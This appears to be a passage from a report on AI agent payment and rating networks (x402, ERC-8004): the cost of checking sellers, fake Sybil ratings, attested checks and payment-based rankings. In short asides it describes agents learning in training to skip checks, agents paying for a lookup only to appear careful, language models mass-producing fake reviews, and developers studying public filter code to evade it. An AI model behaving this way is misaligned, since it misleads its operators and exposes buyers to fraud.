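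The agent then has to read the record it fetched. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Suppose the record contains 20 ratings of 100 tokens each, the agent writes 300 tokens to reach a decision, and the model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading then costs 0.2 cents and writing 0.15 cents, for a total of 0.35 cents. With 200 ratings, the total rises to 2.15 cents. These are rough estimates, and prices vary widely between models.

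Checking also takes time. CryptoSlate's headline figure for an x402 payment is 200 milliseconds. The closest measurements for reading the record come from *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which timed two other kinds of automated check. A filter that classified messages as safe or unsafe took about 0.4 seconds, and a tool that split an answer into claims and searched the web for each one took 16 seconds. Weighing a short record probably takes closer to 0.4 seconds, and investigating suspicious reviews closer to 16. A company that needs contracts translated can easily wait 16 seconds, but an agent that makes hundreds of small data requests can't.

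The cost of telling genuine reviews from false ones is the hardest to estimate. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for the standard, warns that an agent requesting a seller's average rating must supply a list of reviewers to include, so the agent still has to decide whom to list. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouping the reviewers that shared a source. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network. No agent could afford to repeat this work for a small purchase. Perret and colleagues warn that false reviews may become even harder to detect because language models can mass-produce plausible ones.

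### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent wants to buy a piece of data for one cent, and there is a 5% chance that the data is worthless. A check that always catches worthless data saves 0.05 cents on average, so it is worth at most that much. Coinbase's processing fee alone is twice that. If the purchase costs $100 and the risk is the same, the check is worth up to $5, which is enough for the agent to read millions of tokens while investigating.

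At this failure rate, a perfect check is worthwhile only if the purchase costs more than 20 times as much as the check.

| What the agent pays for | Cost of the check | Smallest purchase that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The processing fee only | 0.1 cents | 2 cents |
| The fee and 20 ratings to read (estimate) | 0.45 cents | 9 cents |
| The fee and 200 ratings to read (estimate) | 2.25 cents | 45 cents |

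However, if the agent uses the one-cent data to decide on a $100 order, bad data could cost it much more than a cent.

Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent gains half a cent from each good purchase, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of good sellers. If the agent has no other seller, these rejections cost it about 0.024 cents per purchase, roughly half of what a perfect check was worth.

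### One check for many purchases

An agent that buys from the same seller repeatedly can check once and store the result. If the 5% risk comes from sellers that always deliver worthless data, avoiding one saves a dollar over 100 one-cent purchases, so a check is worth 5 cents on average. A check that costs 0.45 cents breaks even after nine purchases.

This holds only if the agent can't tell that the data is worthless. If it can, it will stop buying after the first purchase and lose only one cent. The check then saves at most 0.05 cents on average, however many purchases the agent had planned, and buying once is the cheapest way to test a seller. Storing results is most useful when poor quality is hard to notice, as with subtly wrong translations.

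Stored results also go out of date. Suppose a good seller turns bad with probability *h* at each purchase, the buyer doesn't notice, and a new check always reveals it. If the buyer checks once every *n* purchases, it pays *k*/*n* per purchase for checks and loses about *hLn*/2 to sellers that have turned bad, where *k* is the cost of a check and *L* is the loss from a bad purchase. The sum is lowest when

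*n* = √(2*k*/(*hL*))

If *k* is 0.45 cents, *L* is one cent and *h* is one in a thousand, the agent should check about once every 30 purchases. If *L* is $100, the formula gives an interval of less than one purchase, so the agent should check every time.

Sharing a result between buyers saves even more than storing it. If 1,000 agents each plan to make a single one-cent purchase from the same seller, a check is worth 50 cents to them in total, even if all of them would notice a bad purchase. The more thorough check in the table would cost them about 0.002 cents each. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* provides a shared check by combining four scores, for feedback, validation, resistance to Sybil identities and reliability, into one rating that anyone can look up. But a shared check raises the same funding problem as the record itself, and if many buyers rely on one formula, a seller that learns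 to beat it can deceive all of them.

A seller could instead prove its own reliability and spare every buyer the work of checking. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market in which sellers can pay for evidence about how their pricing agents behave. Sellers provide too little of it because they don't share in what buyers save on inspections. They can also provide too much if the evidence helps them charge higher prices.

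### Evidence that an agent checked

Under ERC-8004, filing a rating creates a public event but looking one up doesn't, so other agents can't see which ratings an agent has read. Remedies such as pre-assessment, in which agents refuse to deal with those that haven't contributed, therefore need other evidence of checking.

Paid lookups could provide evidence that an agent made a check. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension that makes a server sign a receipt for every paid request, with the web address requested, the payer's wallet and the time. A buyer can attach the receipt to a review to show that it bought the service, but the receipt doesn't show whether the buyer looked into the seller first. If a rating service sold lookups this way, with a separate web address for each seller's record, its receipts would show which wallet had fetched which record, and when. For services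 that issue no receipts, a contributor to Ethereum's discussion forum points to zkTLS, a technique for proving that data came from a particular web service.

Neither kind of proof shows that the agent read the record. An agent that wanted only to look careful could pay 0.1 cents for the lookup and skip the reading, which costs 0.35 cents. Observers also can't tell from receipts whether an agent skipped other checks, unless they know how many purchases it made. Payments on a public blockchain are visible, but Xiong and colleagues found that it is often unclear which agent a payment belongs to.

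If observers can trace payments, they may not need to see the check. Under stern judging, a buyer that pays a seller with a bad record loses its own good reputation, whether or not it checked. If 5% of sellers are bad, a buyer that never checks pays a bad one about once in 20 purchases. For one-cent purchases, a 0.45-cent check is then worthwhile if paying a bad seller costs the buyer at least 8 cents in lost business, on top of the wasted cent.

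However, someone has to impose that loss. A seller has little reason to ask for receipts or check a buyer's reputation, because turning away a careless buyer means giving up a sale, whereas a donor saves by refusing. A marketplace that loses customers when fraud spreads has a better reason to require receipts.

Rating services can also log which accounts fetched which records, but outsiders would have to take the service's word for these logs, and the logs may not last. On Agentverse, an agent-hosting platform that Dey and Viradecha audited in early 2026, developers could retrieve only their agents' recent logs and couldn't search them. Logs are more useful to an operator supervising its own agents. The operator can compare their lookups with their purchases and correct any agent that has stopped checking. It doesn't need other agents to cooperate, and it has a reason to do this if it bears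 the losses from bad purchases.

### Proving which program ran

Jin and colleagues offer stronger evidence. In their system, a developer publishes the code of a check and runs it together with the agent in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs a statement containing it and a fingerprint of the request and response. Anyone can then confirm that the published code produced that response. Jin and colleagues tried 210 times to alter the code, the statement or the response, and the verification detected every attempt.

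They used the system for safety filters, but the published code could just as well fetch a seller's record before it releases a payment. Creating the signed statement took about 0.1 seconds and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The agent ran about a third more slowly than on an ordinary server, and the server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent. The extra server cost is roughly 0.02 cents per purchase if the agent makes 1,000 purchases an hour, and 1.8 cents if it makes ten. *KNOX* (2026), which also uses hardware to certify that AI agents are monitored, reports that its monitor adds less than 0.5% to the computing cost.

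The proof shows that a check ran, but not how good the check was. The safety filter in Jin and colleagues' experiment missed 46% of unsafe messages, and they warn that a dishonest developer can study the public code to find ways around it.

Such proofs might also help with reporting. In the model by Santos and colleagues, donors help recipients that seem likely to report, which gives recipients a reason to pretend they will. If the published code filed a rating after every purchase, a seller could confirm before the deal that the buyer's software would report. The buyer's operator could still switch the machine off before it filed the rating, but requiring a deposit that the program recovered by filing would discourage this.

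### Platforms that check every payment

If a platform checks every payment, a buyer that uses it can't skip the check. Coinbase's service already declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. *Categorical Compliance Screening Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposes a standard record of such decisions. Each record contains the outcome (allow, refer or deny), the time and the company that did the screening. It also includes a fingerprint of the previous record, so an auditor can detect a deletion years later.

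Payment companies do this screening because the law requires it, and it doesn't show whether a translator does good work. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system that makes the seller's trustworthiness a condition of payment. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, in dollars for example. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one uses it up.

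If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a cheat and its Sybil identities, the cheat can never put more than $20 of their money at risk at one time, however many identities it creates. An ordinary reputation score sets no such limit, because a buyer might rely on the same inflated rating to spend one dollar or ten thousand.

Processing a payment in this system costs about 4 to 21 cents, or 4 to 21 times the price of a one-cent purchase. At a 5% failure rate, the system would be worthwhile only for purchases above roughly $0.80 to $4.20, even if it prevented every loss. For very small payments, platforms will probably have to rely on simpler checks whose cost they can spread over many buyers.

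### One decision for many agents

In practice, a developer chooses a default, such as looking up every seller or none. An operator may then set a budget that allows only a few lookups. Training can also affect an agent's behaviour without anyone choosing a checking policy. Xie's model is closer to this arrangement than the evolutionary models are. The people behind the agents choose rules in advance, software enforces them, and the agents buy evidence only when they expect it to be worth more than it costs.

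Central control could make cooperation collapse faster. In the donation game example, at least 20% of agents must check to make defection unprofitable. Suppose 30% check, and five-sixths of those run one developer's software. If the developer switches off checking to save money, the share of agents that check falls to 5% overnight. When agents imitate one another gradually, checking becomes profitable again once defectors exceed 10% of the population, and individual agents can respond by checking. Under central control, recovery has to wait until the developer notices the losses and turns checking back on.

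Making fewer checks lowers the next bill, but the fraud those checks would have prevented isn't visible until it happens. Agents may also learn to skip checks during training if the developer rewards them for completing purchases quickly and cheaply and the training environment contains few cheats. Identical copies of an agent also lack the random variation that brings back extinct strategies in the models.

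The same control can restore checking just as quickly. Under simple standing or stern judging, checkers had to make up about 24% of a population of defectors before they could spread. In a large population, that many agents will hardly ever switch by chance, but one update from a large developer could switch them.

A large operator also keeps more of the benefit of its own checks. In the earlier market example, a check cost 2, a cheat cost the buyer 40, and sellers stayed honest if at least 40% of buyers checked. When buyers decide separately, 5% of sellers cheat, and each buyer loses an average of 2 per purchase, either to cheats or to the cost of checking. An operator that runs half of all buyers could deter cheating on its own by checking 80% of its purchases. This would cost it 1.6 per purchase, less than the 2 it loses otherwise, and would protect the other half of the market for free.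 An operator with a tenth of the buyers couldn't deter cheating on its own even if it checked every purchase.

The large operator would have to keep checking even after it stopped finding cheats. If its agents checked only when the current risk justified it, they would stop, and cheating would return. The operator would need a fixed rule for checking, and sellers would need some reason to believe it follows that rule, such as a hardware proof. Sellers must also be unable to recognise the operator's agents, or they could deal honestly with those agents and cheat everyone else.

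How often an agent checks track records depends largely on who chooses the setting and who pays for mistakes. A developer that pays for its agents' tokens, but not for its customers' bad purchases, has a reason to make checking rare by default. An operator that pays for both has a reason to make it more frequent, at least for purchases large enough to justify the cost.

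## What live agent payment networks show

Software agents already pay and rate one another on public blockchains, where researchers can count the payments and ratings. Most of the payments use the x402 protocol. When an agent requests a paid web page or data service, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A facilitator, such as the one Coinbase runs, then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The money is usually USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

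The ratings are in the ERC-8004 registries, which opened on Ethereum in January 2026. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but anyone else can, even without having dealt with it. According to its page at Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the standard leaves payments to other protocols, although a reviewer can attach proof of payment. An agent can therefore buy from a seller it has no way to rate.

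### Millions of payments and far fewer ratings

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66.1 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 sellers $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. The work comes from Circle, which issues USDC and benefits if agents pay one another this way.

Ramji and colleagues contrast these payments with "fewer than 4,000" voluntary ratings, which they attribute to Xiong and colleagues' study of ERC-8004. But that study counted 155,300 ratings from 3,767 reviewers by 13 May 2026. "Fewer than 4,000" would fit either the number of reviewers or the 3,058 ratings on Ethereum alone. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains by 3 August.

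With the August count, payments outnumber ratings by about 125 to 1, instead of more than 16,000 to 1. The payments and ratings come from separate systems, so neither ratio measures how often payments are rated.

Comparing ratings with payments also overstates how rare ratings are, since an agent that buys data from the same seller 500 times has little reason to rate it 500 times. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, but only about 719,000 different pairs of payer and recipient. Base had about 419,000 ratings in August, so ratings aren't especially rare relative to the number of pairs, but few have any visible connection to a purchase.

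### Who writes the ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the registries until 13 May. They also fetched the files attached to the ratings and looked for a payment reference or a task number.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
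| Ratings with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with ratings only from suspect reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Reviewers might have bought something without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for any USDC payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other ratings may still be genuine, because an agent could pay from one account and rate from another.

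The share of suspect reviewers is also uncertain. Ling and colleagues point out that companies hosting agents for many customers often fund them all from one account, so some reviewers flagged for sharing a funding source may be independent. Other signs of automation are harder to explain innocently. The 76 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote an average of 387 ratings each, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

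Even honest ratings are difficult to combine, because the standard lets reviewers record any number under any label. Some reviewers using the label "review" give scores out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 732 entries record an agent's revenue, with an average value of about 1,640. If an agent has four ratings of 90 and one revenue entry of 1,640, a buyer that averages all five gets a score of 400.

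Moving a score costs very little because most agents have few ratings. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 100, one more top rating would lift the median agent past 90, and five or fewer would do the same for 68–88% of agents, depending on the blockchain. The cost rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, but that was 259 times the cost of moving its score. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and tying ratings to verified transactions.

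These registries differ from Suzuki and Kimura's model, where nobody gains by reporting. A seller can gain from a good rating, so whoever promotes the seller has a reason to pay the fee. An honest buyer has no such reason, and even a fee of 0.27 cents may deter it. The record can therefore keep growing while hardly any real customers contribute to it.

### Are silent buyers free riding?

By May, buyers had made well over 100 million x402 payments on Base, but only 669 ratings there included a reference to one. In eBay's early years, about half of buyers left feedback. The contrast suggests that agents leave reporting to others, but it could have several other explanations.

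Much of the traffic may be artificial, and an operator that pays its own accounts has no seller to rate. Ling and colleagues traced the flow of money on Base and classified 21.2% of payments as fictitious, because an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group of accounts. Another 63.8% took place within groups of linked accounts. The remaining 15.0% reached someone outside the payer's group.

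Operators have a reason to create such traffic, because public rankings count payments and some crypto tokens are promoted using the same numbers. It also costs them almost nothing. The facilitators paid the blockchain fees, which came to roughly $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, traffic fell sharply, although some operators were winding down their campaigns that month anyway.

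These shares may not apply to Ramji and colleagues' data. About a fifth of the payments on Base were made by accounts to themselves, almost all in November 2025. Ramji and colleagues' data start later and exclude such payments. Some payments between linked accounts may also involve real customers of a hosting company. Even if only 15% of the 66.1 million payments went to independent sellers, that would be about 10 million purchases. Artificial traffic can explain most of the gap between payments and ratings, but probably not all of it.

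It is also unclear how many of the real buyers are AI agents. A blockchain doesn't show whether a language model, a simple script or a person decided to pay. Ling and colleagues found that customers of advertised services tend to pay at particular times of day, while operators' accounts pay around the clock, so much of the real demand may come from people. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, raises the same doubt about activity in the Ethereum registry.

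Many buyers also don't come back. Of the 136,646 buyers in Ramji and colleagues' data for the 90 days before 21 June, only 3,656 (2.7%) bought anything in the next 30 days. A buyer that is about to leave has even less to gain from improving the record than one that will need it again.

One-off buyers explain why so many accounts never write a rating, but they make few of the payments. In the 30 days that Jin, Wu and colleagues studied, the average buyer on Base made 689 payments. Ling and colleagues found that only 6% of customers of advertised services were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Regular customers therefore had many opportunities to rate a seller.

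The systems are also young, and buyers may not have software that submits ratings yet. In May, only 3–15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had both a valid description and a declared service. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue that advertised paid services on Base, only 52% responded with a valid request for payment.

The number of ratings on Base more than tripled between the May and August counts. This comparison is rough because the two studies gathered their data differently and the later one found fewer ratings on BNB Smart Chain. It also doesn't show whether more customers had started reporting, since Jin, Wu and colleagues didn't check the ratings for proof of payment.

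Finally, many purchases may be too small to be worth rating. Unlike a buyer, a reviewer normally pays its own blockchain fee. The median fee for a rating is about a quarter of the median x402 payment on Base, and more than five times that payment on Ethereum. Base has 79% of all ratings, which fits this explanation. But BNB Smart Chain, where a rating costs only slightly more than on Base, has 62% of the registered agents and 2% of the ratings, so the fee can't be the only obstacle.

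A buyer that stays silent because a rating costs too much behaves as Suzuki and Kimura's model predicts. Whether its silence harms anyone depends on what others would have learned from the rating. If a seller takes one cent from each buyer and delivers nothing, a warning that costs 0.27 cents saves buyers as a group money once it prevents a single purchase. Another good rating for a seller that everyone already trusts saves them nothing. Missing warnings therefore matter much more than missing praise, but none of these studies measures how many purchases went wrong.

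The evidence is consistent with free riding on reporting but doesn't establish it. A proper test would track known customers and record what they bought, whether it was any good and whether they rated it. The public data rarely allow this because several agents may share one payment account, and 668 of the 669 payment references on Base lead to a single escrow service that pools money for many sellers.

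### Ratings that need no reports

Ramji and colleagues avoid the reporting problem by deriving ratings from payments. Their system, Anduin, starts with the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds those sellers' other customers, and then finds where else those customers have spent money.

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid one translator $4. Another customer has paid the same translator $8 and a proofreader $8, and a third customer has paid each of them $1. Anduin can score the proofreader in three ways:

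- The strict version gives it 4, because the purchasing agent's own $4 limits the total.
- The separate version applies that limit to each customer individually and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The pooled version multiplies the $4 by the number of customers that the two sellers share and lets those customers use the total unevenly. This gives 8.

Creating Sybil identities doesn't by itself raise these scores. If the sellers a buyer already uses are honest, a fake seller's score can't exceed the amount its operator has spent with those sellers.

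Ramji and colleagues tested the system on 813 buyers that later paid an established seller for the first time. They checked how often each method had ranked that seller first, out of an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the minimum cost of getting a fake seller ranked first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of taking first place |
|---|---|---|
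| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 |
| Spending by customers in common | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, separate | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The pooled version is about as accurate as counting customers in common, but manipulating it costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 cost is about 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so manipulation would lose money unless the fake seller earned more than $8,259 from them.

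The protection is weaker against attacks with smaller goals. Taking first place with the largest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554, so an agent that considers a long list of sellers is easier to mislead than one that takes only the first. Ranking by the number of buyers has the same weakness, because a place in the top 25 would cost $310, while first place would cost more than $200,000.

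The accuracy test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers choose, not whether they were satisfied. An agent that pays a cheat once can't register a complaint, and it leaves the same record as one that received good work. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a seller, instead of the amount, the pooled version ranked the next seller first for 25.5% of buyers. But about half of all buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them.

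New buyers see no seller ratings, because Anduin has none of their past payments to start from. One purchase is enough to produce some ratings, but newcomers make that purchase without any, and they know the least about the market. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers, which someone would have to maintain. New sellers also remain unrated until a customer with suitable connections pays them.

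Every buyer in this system reports simply by paying, so Suzuki and Kimura's silent agents would gain nothing by withholding reports. But free riding could take another form. The first buyer to try an unknown seller takes a risk, and its payment helps later buyers find that seller, so a selfish agent would rather let others go first. If most agents chose only highly rated sellers, good newcomers might never get a first customer.

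AgentValve, the payment system that limits how much trust a cheat can exploit, asks buyers for a report but sets a deadline, after which any client can close the transaction without one. This prevents buyers who never report from tying up the system's capacity indefinitely. Somebody still has to close those transactions, and Zhang and colleagues assume that an honest client eventually will. They mention that a system could reward clients for this otherwise unpaid work.

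### Does anyone read the record?

Anduin removes the work of reporting but not of checking, since a buyer or a service must still calculate the scores and use them. None of these studies measures how often buyers check a track record before they pay. They rely on blockchain records, which don't show lookups under ERC-8004.

Companies that sell lookups could supply some of the missing data. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 API* lets customers fetch agents' ratings and calculated scores from 15 main blockchains. Graph Advocate sells an *agent score* for 2 cents over x402 and suggests using it before paying an unfamiliar agent. Each of these purchases involves a public payment, so researchers could count payments to scoring services to get a minimum figure for checking, which would leave out free lookups.

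Paid checks are probably rare at current prices. A 2-cent score costs twice as much as the median x402 purchase. At a 5% failure rate, even a perfect check at this price is worthwhile only for purchases above 40 cents, while the average payment in Jin, Wu and colleagues' data was 5.5 cents. According to Graph Advocate, its score covers an agent's identity and activity on the blockchain, not the quality of its work, so it would miss many failures.

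If buyers relied on ratings, agents with better reputations should attract more business. OB-David found that, after some adjustments, more active agents on Ethereum tend to have better reputations, but cautions that the relationship isn't strictly causal. Active agents may also collect more good ratings because they have more customers or because their owners promote them more.

Buyers that ignore the ERC-8004 ratings may not be losing much. In May, about seven in eight rated agents on Base had ratings only from suspect reviewers.
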